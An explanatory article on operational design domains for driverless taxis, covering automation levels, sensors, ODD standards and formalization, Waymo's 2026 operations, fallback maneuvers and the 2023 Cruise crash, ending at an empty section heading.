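# Operational design domains: why robotaxis work in some cities and struggle in others

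## Levels of automation and how driverless taxis work

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Passengers book it through an app, and no one in the car is responsible for driving. Operators call such a car "driverless". Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, also uses the term "rider-only" for driving "without a human specialist behind the wheel" (*From the road*, 2026). Engineers use the term "automated driving system" for the hardware and software that together do all the driving.

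Each driverless taxi system is limited to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light, traffic, area) in which its makers intend it to work. Phoenix and San Francisco have had driverless taxis for years, but New York has none.

### The SAE levels

In 2014, SAE International, a standards body for the transport industries, published a scale of driving automation called J3016, which it revises periodically. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, adopted the scale in 2016. The levels run from 0 to 5 and differ in how they divide the driving between human and machine.

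At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may sound a warning or brake in an emergency. Level 1 automates either steering or speed, such as with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. Level 2 automates both, but the human must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over without notice. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, so the human may look away but must take the wheel when the system signals. Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 system for freeway traffic jams, at up to 40 miles per hour, until January 2026.

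Level 4, the level of driverless taxis, removes that last duty. The system does all the driving and also handles its own fallback, meaning whatever has to happen when a part fails or when conditions go beyond what the system can handle. If a Level 3 car can't cope with a construction zone where a worker is directing traffic by hand, the driver has to take over. A Level 4 car must either get through or bring itself safely to a stop. The system has this responsibility only inside its ODD. A Level 5 system would have no such limits, but nobody has built one.

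A higher level of automation means that responsibility has shifted from the human to the machine, not that the machine can handle more roads. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can work on almost any road in the country because a human is there to catch its mistakes. A Level 4 system may work in only part of one city.

### The driving loop

Many times a second, a robotaxi senses its surroundings, works out where it is, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path, and steers and brakes to follow it. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 59 feet in a second, so a system that repeats this cycle ten times a second can revise its plan about every six feet.

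Most operators use cameras, lidar and radar together. Cameras record the color and fine detail needed to identify traffic lights, lane paint and the brake lights of the car in front. They do not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from apparent size or overlapping views. Glare or darkness can also make the image unusable.

Lidar measures distance directly by sending out short pulses of laser light and timing their echoes. If an echo returns after a time *t*, the object is at a distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and the division by two allows for the trip out and back. An echo after 200 billionths of a second means the object is about 30 meters (100 feet) away. With a very large number of pulses, the lidar builds a cloud of points that traces the shapes of cars, curbs and people, day or night.

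Radar works in a similar way with radio waves, and it also measures speed. Because of the Doppler effect, waves that bounce off an approaching object come back at a slightly higher frequency. The shift is 2*vf*/*c*, where *v* is the object's approach speed, *f* is the radar's frequency, and *c* is the speed of light. For a typical 77-gigahertz car radar and an object approaching at 10 meters per second (22 miles per hour), the shift is about 5,000 cycles per second, which electronics can measure easily. Radio waves also get through rain and fog better than light does. But radar produces a coarse picture, so radar alone would not reliably distinguish a child at the curb from a mailbox.

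Cameras, lidar and radar tend to fail in different circumstances, so one can often cover for another. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, along with microphones that pick up sirens. Tesla does without lidar and relies on cameras, which are cheaper, arguing that humans already drive by sight.

The car must also determine its position more precisely than satellite positioning allows. Satellite positioning can be off by several meters, more than the width of a lane, and tall buildings make the error worse. Waymo and many of its competitors therefore prepare a detailed map of every street before they offer rides there. The map records lane edges, curbs, stop lines, crosswalks and which traffic light governs which lane. The car matches its sensor data against the map to determine its position to within roughly ten centimeters. The map also gives the software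 the expected location of a traffic light before the light comes into view. But streets change, and when the sensor data don't match the map, the system has to recognize that the map is out of date.

Next, the software estimates several possible movements for each nearby pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, and how likely each movement is. The planner then looks for a path that does well across those possibilities, weighing the risk of a collision against traffic law, comfort and delay. In a toy example with invented numbers, a cyclist approaching a parked van has a 90 percent chance of riding straight on and a 10 percent chance of swerving out. Passing closely causes no harm in the first case and 1,000 units of harm in the second, so its expected harm is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units. Slowing down causes a delay that counts as 2 units of harm in either case, so the planner slows down even though the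 cyclist will probably ride straight on. Real planners compare many paths, and neural networks trained on recorded driving now do much of the weighing.

Control is the last step. The system turns the chosen path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes, measures how the car responds, and corrects any deviation from the path. Because no human can step in, a Level 4 car also needs backups for the parts it needs to stop safely, such as its brakes and steering.

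Much of this technology carries over from one city to another. Lidar measures distance the same way in Tampa as in Phoenix. But each city needs its own map, and software that learned to predict how drivers and pedestrians behave in one city may be less accurate in another.

### Remote assistance

A driverless car can request advice from a remote human assistant when its software can't determine with confidence what to do. For example, a delivery truck may block the lane, and the only way around it may cross a double yellow line. The car can send its camera images to the assistant, who may answer a question about the scene or suggest a route past the truck. The car still does the driving and uses its own sensors to avoid a collision while following the advice.

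In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a human steers the car over a video link, and any delay in the link becomes more dangerous as speed rises. A remote assistant does not steer, brake or monitor each car for mistakes. Remote assistance can therefore help a car that has stopped because its software cannot determine how to proceed, but it cannot prevent a crash that is one second away.

Using data from California's Public Utilities Commission, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's remote team assisted cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four for every hundred rides, or one for every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, although Waymo drove 18 percent more miles and gave 3 percent fewer rides. A car that requests help in unclear situations may well be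 safer than one that continues without it, so a stop is not necessarily a failure. But remote assistants' work evidently grows with the miles driven, and a larger fleet will need more assistants unless the cars need help less often.

### The operators

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel. Zoox was already carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas when Waymo arrived there, according to a report from Taiwan, Sun Media's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026). By then Nevada's transport regulator had allowed Tesla up to 5,000 vehicles in the county around Las Vegas and Waymo up to 1,000, though the number either company has on the road may be much lower.

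Three other large operators are Chinese. Baidu, the search company, runs Apollo Go, whose best-known city is Wuhan. Pony.ai carries passengers in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide is based in Guangzhou and has a second center of operations in Abu Dhabi.

### Waymo in December 2026

As of the start of December 2026, Waymo serves 15 American cities with roughly 4,000 vehicles, though published counts of its cities differ.

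The figure of 15 cities comes from Waymo's map of its service, which Hong (2026) consulted at the end of October for *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gave the same number on November 17. In early September, Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the total at 14, and Las Vegas became the 15th two weeks later.

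On the same day as Paoletto, though, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported 13 operating areas and attributed the number to the company. The 13 include Austin, one of the five with freeway service, so the count can't have left out both Austin and Atlanta, the two cities that Waymo marks "Ride on Uber" because passengers there book through Uber's app. Waymo may have counted only the areas open to everyone and not those that still required an invitation, or the figure may have been old. The blogger Mario Herger also counted 13 on September 1, before Las Vegas opened. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) then listed 14 areas in a table but said there were really 15 with San José, which most counts treat as part of the San Francisco Bay Area. Two weeks later, *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) gave the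 count as 16. Fifteen is the best-supported figure for cities, and the basis for the 13 remains uncertain.

Herger's table is more useful for its other columns. It relays an attempt by Bloomberg to break down the fleet by area as of September 1:

| Metropolitan area | Vehicles | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
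| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | over 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

These figures add up to at least 3,800 vehicles, about two-thirds of them in the first three areas. In much of the rest of the country, Waymo has a few dozen cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had reached 4,000 by October and that the company planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 for the end of 2026, which would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

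Weekly rides are harder to establish. Hong notes that Waymo reported more than 400,000 a week in February 2026, and Electrek describes a goal of one million paid rides a week by the end of the year. The only firm figure for September is Hubbard's, of about 357,000 rides a week in California. California had about 55 percent of the fleet in Herger's table, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be about 650,000 a week. It is probably lower, because service in many of the other cities had only just begun. Herger's estimate of four million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, looks too high. It assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, but all of California averaged fewer than 1.3 million a month in July and August.

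All of these rides now use only ordinary streets. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's ban doesn't apply, but kept its city service running. In New York, Waymo never began passenger service. The city permitted it to test eight vehicles with safety drivers, trained employees who can take over, and Vital City's *Where's Waymo?* reports that those permits expired on March 31, 2026. Waymo tested the same kind of car in New York that was already carrying passengers in Phoenix with no one at the wheel. Why is the same vehicle allowed and able to carry passengers in some cities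 but not others?

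## What an operational design domain is and how it is specified

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the automation levels, formally defines an ODD as the conditions that a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed" to handle. These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent, though the definition allows others. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle drives only on a certain military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

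The term "operational design domain" is newer than the automation levels. SAE's first edition of J3016, in 2014, used "driving mode" for a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the second edition, introduced "operational design domain" for most of these uses. SAE now advises against using "driving mode" this way because it leaves out many of the conditions that matter, such as whether a car cruising at high speed is in sunshine or sleet.

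Each driving feature has a single ODD, which may include many conditions, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are met at once. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that a manufacturer may also set them for business reasons, such as expected revenue or its approach to risk. A city may therefore lie outside a robotaxi's ODD even though the car could drive there.

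An automation level means little without the ODD that goes with it. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on tracks closed to other traffic. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, point out that one Level 4 vehicle may be able to drive at night while another may not. They propose a short code to show such differences. In their example, "US | ⋆ | H+ | NR | v3 | none" describes a system for American highways, including ramps and construction sites, that shares the road with all kinds of road users. It drives by day or night and on wet or dry roads, but not in ice, snow or fog, and it stays below 60 kilometers per hour (37 miles per hour). "None" means that it has no other requirements, such as a vehicle ahead to follow. The code makes systems easy to compare, but it cannot specify how much rain a system can handle.

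### Standards for describing an ODD

The International Organization for Standardization supplies the detail. In its standard ISO 34503, ISO (2023) sorts driving conditions into three groups:

- **Scenery** covers everything fixed in place, including road types, lanes, signs, surfaces, junctions, bridges and tunnels, as well as temporary structures such as roadworks. Traffic lights and movable bridges also count.
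- **Environmental conditions** are weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and connectivity, meaning the signals that a vehicle needs for communication or positioning.
- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

ISO does not set a minimum ODD, so a shuttle confined to one parking lot and a robotaxi that covers a whole city can both follow the standard.

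The three groups come from PAS 1883, an earlier British document that the standards body BSI published in 2020. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) gives numbers for many of the conditions. Light rain falls at less than 2.5 millimeters (0.1 inch) an hour, moderate rain at up to 7.6 millimeters and heavy rain at up to 50. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, and night means less than 1 lux.

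Even a numerical limit can be vague. Khastgir requires anyone who states a rainfall rate to include the period and area over which they measured it. Ten millimeters of rain in an hour could all fall in ten minutes, at a rate of 60 millimeters per hour. A car with a limit of 50 millimeters per hour would then be outside its ODD during the downpour, even though the hourly average was within the limit.

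After ISO adopted much of this work, BSI turned its own document into a guide to the international standard, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025). DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, compared national and international approaches and found that all of them include fixed features such as road geometry, but they differ on whether an ODD should include visibility and traffic density. This difference matters in a place like Manhattan, because if the ODD doesn't include traffic density, heavy traffic alone can't take a car outside it.

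ASAM, a German standards body, released the first full version of OpenODD, a computer-readable format for ODDs, in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). It lets a developer write an ODD as rules that include or exclude particular conditions, and convert those rules between formats such as spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. The University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready* describes the aim as letting manufacturers and public authorities check whether a vehicle may drive in a given area. This requires the authority to describe its roads in the same terms the manufacturer uses for its car.

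### The ODD as a set

Words such as "condition" and "restriction" are still open to interpretation. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, replaces them with set theory. He starts with the operational domain, the conditions that exist on the road whether or not anyone designed a system for them. Suppose that *n* attributes, such as road type and rainfall, describe these conditions. Let *D*₁ be the set of values that the first attribute can take, *D*₂ the set for the second, and so on. The operational domain, OD, is then the set of all possible combinations:

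OD = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ

The sign × means that each combination takes one value from every set. If road type has three values and the presence of pedestrians has two, the operational domain contains six combinations, such as (motorway, no pedestrians).

A specification, Spec, is a list of requirements that a combination either satisfies or does not. The ODD contains the combinations that satisfy it:

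ODD = {*x* ∈ OD : Spec(*x*) is true}

The ODD is the set of all combinations *x* in the operational domain for which the specification is true. At each moment the car meets one combination, called its current operational domain, and it is inside its ODD if that combination belongs to the set.

Shakeri's example is a system that may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and at speeds up to 60 kilometers per hour. He writes the last requirement as "speed < 60", which puts a car traveling at exactly 60 outside the ODD, although his description includes it. The slip is harmless in an example, but it shows how easily a boundary can change when a document is turned into software.

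Shakeri suggests, as a basic rule, that if a specification leaves out an attribute, it allows every value of that attribute. A specification that doesn't mention road type, for example, allows every road type. He calls this the "permissive assumption" and notes that stricter rules are possible. Khastgir's specification has a similar rule for broad terms. A developer who claims a general category, such as roundabouts, must comply with all the types listed under it, including double and mini-roundabouts. Under both rules, developers who leave out details take on more conditions, so they have good reason to be specific.

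### What an ODD is often confused with

A robotaxi app's map shows the service area, where the operator currently offers rides. Geography is only one part of an ODD, and an operator may serve only some of the ODD's geographic area because it has too few cars or no depot nearby. The permitted area is a legal limit, which a regulator can change without any change to the car.

The freeway ban of November 2026 shows how these limits can change separately. In California, the permitted area shrank. In Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the law still allowed Waymo's freeway rides, and only the service shrank. Neither decision by itself changed what the software could do.

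An ODD also differs from the conditions a car actually meets. The ODD is part of the design, so it stays the same when a storm arrives. ISO uses another term, "target operational domain", for the conditions of the place where a developer intends to deploy, which in Denver include snow. If the target operational domain goes beyond the ODD, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk. A robotaxi operator could, for example, suspend service when snow is forecast.

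Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), who work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, argue in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that an ODD describes where a system may drive but not what it must be able to do there. For example, an ODD can include city intersections without mentioning left turns across oncoming traffic. The paper lists 21 behaviors: eight for highways, eight for city streets and five for freight hubs. A behavior becomes a testable "competency" only when it comes with particular conditions and a standard for success. The behavior "change lanes" becomes a competency when the system must do it in rain at 105 kilometers (65 miles) per hour while leaving a two-second gap.

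The list is meant as an illustration, and other engineers might divide driving differently. But the distinction is useful for comparing cities, because two cities may have the same road types, speed limits and weather while one requires far more left turns through gaps in traffic.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer specifies a small ODD for an imaginary city, using six attributes with four possible values each. The rainfall bands are those of PAS 1883, except that everything above moderate rain is combined into one band.

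| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Downtown, inner suburbs, airport | Outer suburbs |
| Road type | Local street, main road | Freeway, unpaved road |
| Rain per hour | None, light (under 2.5 mm), moderate (2.5 to 7.6 mm) | Heavy (over 7.6 mm) |
| Light | Daylight, twilight, dark with street lamps | Dark without street lamps |
| Speed of the car | Up to 25 mph, 26 to 35 mph, 36 to 45 mph | Over 45 mph |
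| Pedestrians | None, a few, many | A crowd in the roadway |

On a dry afternoon, a passenger rides from downtown to the inner suburbs along a main road at 35 miles per hour, past a few pedestrians. The ODD includes all six of these conditions, so the trip is within it.

The next day another passenger takes the same route, and halfway through the trip a storm brings rain at 20 millimeters an hour. The car is now outside its ODD, even though the other five attributes are still within their limits.

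A third passenger wants to travel from downtown to the airport, and the fastest route is a freeway at 60 miles per hour. Both ends of the trip are inside the service area, but the operational design domain doesn't include freeways or that speed. Unlike a sudden storm, this problem is known before the trip starts, and the car can avoid it by taking main roads at a lower speed.

On the fourth trip, the car drives at night along a main road with street lamps, at 45 miles per hour in moderate rain, with a few pedestrians about. Each value is in the table's middle column, so the trip is inside the ODD. But suppose the developer tested rain only in daylight and darkness only on dry roads, mostly at lower speeds in both cases. It would then have no evidence of how the car handles this combination. Rain and higher speed lengthen the car's stopping distance, while darkness and water on the lenses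 shorten the distance at which its cameras can make out a pedestrian. The car may have enough margin for any one of these conditions but too little for all of them together.

Khastgir warns developers about such combinations and notes that a checklist may fail to capture them because it treats each attribute separately. Written rules can capture them, as in his example of a system that may drive at up to 70 miles per hour when it is dry but only 40 in rain. The developer of the imaginary ODD could likewise add a rule against driving faster than 35 miles per hour in moderate rain after dark, or it could test those conditions and keep them in the ODD.

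Developers can easily miss a combination because there are so many. Six attributes with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. The table allows two road types and three values of every other attribute, so 2 × 3⁵ = 486 combinations are inside the ODD. The rule about fast driving on wet nights would remove 18 of those (three areas × two road types × three levels of pedestrian traffic), leaving 468. With ten attributes, the total would exceed a million, and real ODDs have many more than ten.

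Developers can't test every combination on the road, so they have to sample. One approach is to include every pair of values in at least one test. Shinde and colleagues note that researchers have proposed such coverage rules as a practical substitute for testing everything. The example has 240 pairs, and about 20 well-chosen tests can cover them all. Those tests might combine rain, darkness and speed two at a time but never all three together. There are 1,280 possible sets of three values, and 20 tests can cover at most 400 of them.

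### Outside the domain or a failure inside it

When a robotaxi crashes or gets stuck, either the conditions were outside its ODD or the system failed inside it. A failure inside the ODD may be a broken part, such as a dead radar on a clear day, or a mistake by a fully working system, such as misjudging a cyclist's path on an ordinary street. SAE International uses "system failure" only for malfunctions, but failure here includes both because both happen in conditions the developer accepted. In either case, the developer must repair or improve the system. If the conditions were outside the ODD, the developer must find out why the car was there, then improve how the car recognizes the boundary or extend the ODD through more development and testing.

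One objection to this distinction is that the developer writes the ODD, so after any failure it could say that the conditions were outside it. If a car drove into floodwater, the developer could say the ODD never included floods, and if a car hit a pedestrian on a dark, wet road, it could say the ODD never included that combination. If a developer could always do this, its system would never fail inside its ODD, no matter what its cars did.

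SAE's text partly supports the objection. Weather and lane markings can change quickly, and a brief change does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD, because the system determines when conditions require a fallback. In one example, a highway system that needs visible lane lines keeps driving through a short stretch where they are obscured. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the exact boundary to the developer's software. SAE also treats automation levels as statements of design intent, so poor performance does not automatically change a system's level.

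One reply is that leaving the ODD doesn't end the system's responsibility. ISO accepts that no practical ODD can list everything a vehicle may meet, so it asks for an objective boundary and a system that can carry out a fallback when the vehicle crosses it. At Level 4 the system must do this without human help. Before California's ban, for example, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone. If Waymo's ODD included such zones, the cars failed inside it; if not, they failed to recognize the boundary or to respond in time. Either way, the system needs fixing. A developer has a better excuse when conditions change faster than any system or human could react, as when a bridge collapses.

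ISO also requires the developer to write the ODD in a form that others can test. Before deployment, the developer should compare the ODD with what the operating area demands. If the developer records a dated version, any later change will be visible. Investigators can then check the conditions at the time of the crash against the version in force, and a format such as OpenODD would let them do this by computer. In the example, the original table clearly shows that the car was inside its ODD on the night trip. The developer can add a rule about wet nights afterwards, but it can't apply that rule to the earlier crash.

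It also matters how an ODD treats conditions it does not list. The table, for example, does not mention construction zones. Under Shakeri's permissive assumption, they are inside the ODD, so a crash in one is a failure within it. If unlisted conditions were excluded instead, the developer could claim that almost any event fell outside the ODD, because no list is complete. An ODD should therefore state which rule it follows.

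An operator that redraws the boundary by blaming a crash on moderate rain also admits that its cars should not drive in moderate rain. It must then stop service whenever such rain falls or show that it has solved the problem. Those stoppages may cost the operator little in a dry city, but they would be expensive in Miami.

These replies largely answer the objection, but only if the developer finalized the ODD before the event and someone outside the company can read the full version. Either way, a safety record should count every crash that happens while the system is driving, inside or outside the ODD.

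### How much of an ODD is public

The California Public Utilities Commission has published part of Waymo's operational design domain by posting the company's maps of its northern and southern California deployment areas. The captions call them "Operational Design Domain" maps, and lighter shading marks the additional area that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved on November 21, 2025.

The maps let a resident check whether a street lies within the approved boundary. They give no limits for rain, speed or light, and they don't show which combinations of conditions Waymo has tested. A map like these would specify only the first of the six attributes in the imaginary ODD. It also wouldn't show where a passenger can book a ride today, since an approved area can be larger than the service area. Calling a map an ODD encourages people to think that an ODD is just a place, although permits may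 state some of the other limits in words.

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) gives developers a framework and a list of defined terms for explaining their ODDs to public agencies and the general public. The guidance was written for fleets of Level 4 vehicles, such as robotaxis, but following it is voluntary.

Operators may have reasons to withhold a detailed ODD. It would show competitors where a system is weak, and it could help lawyers after a crash. The full test results behind it would also be far more than most readers could use. But a list of limits can be short. Khastgir includes the complete ODD of the Capri project, a British trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, and it takes up less than a page. The vehicle could drive in shared spaces, by day or night, in winds of up to 15 meters per second (34 miles per hour),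 in rain of up to 10 millimeters an hour and in light or moderate snow. The list also covers slopes, road surfaces and the other road users the vehicle might meet.

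## What a vehicle does when conditions leave its domain

When conditions move outside a driverless car's ODD, its software first has to detect the change. The car may then slow down or take another route to get back within its limits, or it may send a question to a remote assistant. If none of this works, the car stops and the operator's staff retrieve it. The order can vary. For example, a car whose main lidar fails at 40 miles per hour has to start braking before a remote assistant could respond.

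### Noticing the change

Some limits are easy to check. The car tracks its position, its speed and the time, so it can detect that the next ramp leads to a freeway it may not use. Other conditions are harder to check because the software has to infer them from sensor data. For example, a pale streak in a camera image could be a worn lane line, a seam of tar or a reflection.

An ODD may refer to hundreds of such conditions, and training a separate detector for each one takes a lot of work. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested a possible shortcut using vision-language models, which are general-purpose AI models that can answer questions about images. Recognizing a new condition requires only a new entry in the model's written instructions.

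The researchers, some of whom work at Volkswagen, extended ISO's list of driving conditions. Their 232 conditions consist of 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 types of weather and 42 "trigger conditions", such as a sign that has become hard to read. They left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialized detectors already handle those. They collected ten photographs of each condition, 2,320 in all, and labeled each with one main condition. They could therefore measure recall, the share of labeled conditions that a model detects, but not false alarms, since a photograph might also contain unlabeled conditions.

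Recall depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o all 232 labels in a single list, its recall was 0.40. Splitting the task among five "experts", one for each group of conditions, raised recall to 0.59, and telling each expert to reason through set criteria raised it to 0.73. When the researchers instead asked the model to identify the type of road first and then look only for conditions that fit it, recall fell to 0.22, apparently because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. The best method needed five queries and more than 24,000 tokens (short units of text) of instructions per image, which is a lot for a car that revises its plan several times a second.

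With the best instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a recall of 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and the smaller open model Molmo 0.45. Maverick had the highest recall on weather, at 0.77, but there were only 120 weather photographs, so it led GPT-4o by about six.

The researchers measured false alarms using Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street photographs with the objects already marked. Its categories are broader and more familiar, and every model had higher recall. GPT-4o found 92 percent of the marked objects, and 82 percent of its reports were correct. Gemini found 98 percent, but only 71 percent of its reports were correct.

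If the model misses a condition on the road, the car could keep driving outside its ODD. At a recall of 0.73, the model misses 27 of every 100 conditions. A car sees the same scene many times, but a worn line looks much the same from one image to the next, so a model that misses it once will probably miss it again. If the errors were independent, three attempts would all fail only about 2 percent of the time (0.27³).

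A false alarm could make the car stop unnecessarily, which Ünal and colleagues note is a hazard in dense traffic. False alarms can also greatly outnumber real ones, because a car spends most of its time inside its ODD. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the car is outside its ODD in one of every 1,000 checks. A monitor that catches every such case but is wrong in 1 percent of the other checks would raise about ten false alarms for each real one.

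The researchers conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model that monitors the ODD on its own in a moving car. They consider it good enough for tasks such as checking a route in advance, where people can review the results. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But most of the photographs show daytime scenes, so even a high score on this test would be weak evidence that a model would perform well on a wet night.

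### Slowing, asking and stopping

A car that detects a change early has more options. If its ODD allows driving in moderate rain after dark only below a certain speed, the car can return to its ODD by slowing down. If a road ahead is closed, it can take another street. Neither option helps much when the condition covers the whole city.

Operators also design their cars to request help in some situations. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that a car may request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. The car then waits at the intersection for an answer, which is cautious as long as the answer comes quickly.

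If the car can't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The name is misleading because the remaining risk need not be "minimal" in any objective sense, according to the safety engineer Philip Koopman in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

A maneuver that brings a car to this state is called a minimal risk maneuver. The simplest is to brake and stay in the lane, which requires little information about the surroundings but leaves a stationary car in traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must first detect what is beside, ahead of and even beneath it. Driving to a parking lot disrupts traffic even less, but it requires the most from a system that may already be failing.

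After the car has stopped, Waymo's support staff contact the passengers. Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their seat belts on, though they may get out if they choose. A remote assistant may be able to help the car continue. If not, a field team has to collect it.

Firefighters and police officers sometimes reach a stopped car before the operator's staff do. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what firefighters do when a robotaxi is in their way. They first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

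An operator can also withdraw the whole fleet by pausing service, as Waymo has done for floods. Sometimes a regulator forces the decision. California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A pause stops new rides immediately, but cars already on the road still have to drop off their passengers and find somewhere to park.

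### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Stopping is safe only if the car makes the right kind of stop. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the street while trying to pull over.

Cruise (2024) later gave the Public Utilities Commission two reports Cruise had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed the technical causes. Koopman combined the timelines from the two reports.

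The Cruise car, which had no passengers, and a human-driven Nissan had pulled away side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the intersection, a pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
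| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while the car is still moving |
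| 5.8 | The car detects wheel slip and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that the car may have been unable to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's crash. But Koopman, citing another part of Exponent's analysis, writes that the car would have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

The car was traveling at 18.4 miles per hour, or 27 feet per second. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, would stop it in about 14 feet. That leaves only roughly 7 feet, or just over a quarter of a second, for the software to recognize the danger and the brakes to respond.

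The second movement was much easier to avoid because the car had already stopped. Exponent found that the car moved again because Cruise's software had misjudged where it was hit. The software chose a maneuver based on its estimate of a collision's severity. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this estimate detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It then tried to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying in place, as it would have after a frontal impact.

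The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the place where the car had stopped. The car then pulled forward at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped early only because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

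Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car was on an ordinary city street, traveling below 20 miles per hour, so this looks like a failure inside the ODD, made worse by the fallback. Cruise paid for both reports, and many passages in the published technical analysis are blacked out. Its account of the pullover is still unflattering to the company. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

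Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who may be underneath. He also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. The Cruise car waited only a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving again. Remote assistants connected within five seconds, but they would still have needed time to understand the scene. A car that waits may block traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for doing so may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over so quickly.

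In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because their software could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash (NHTSA, 2023). Cruise fixed the defect with a software update. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits in a dispute over what Cruise had told regulators about one of its cars dragging a pedestrian.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

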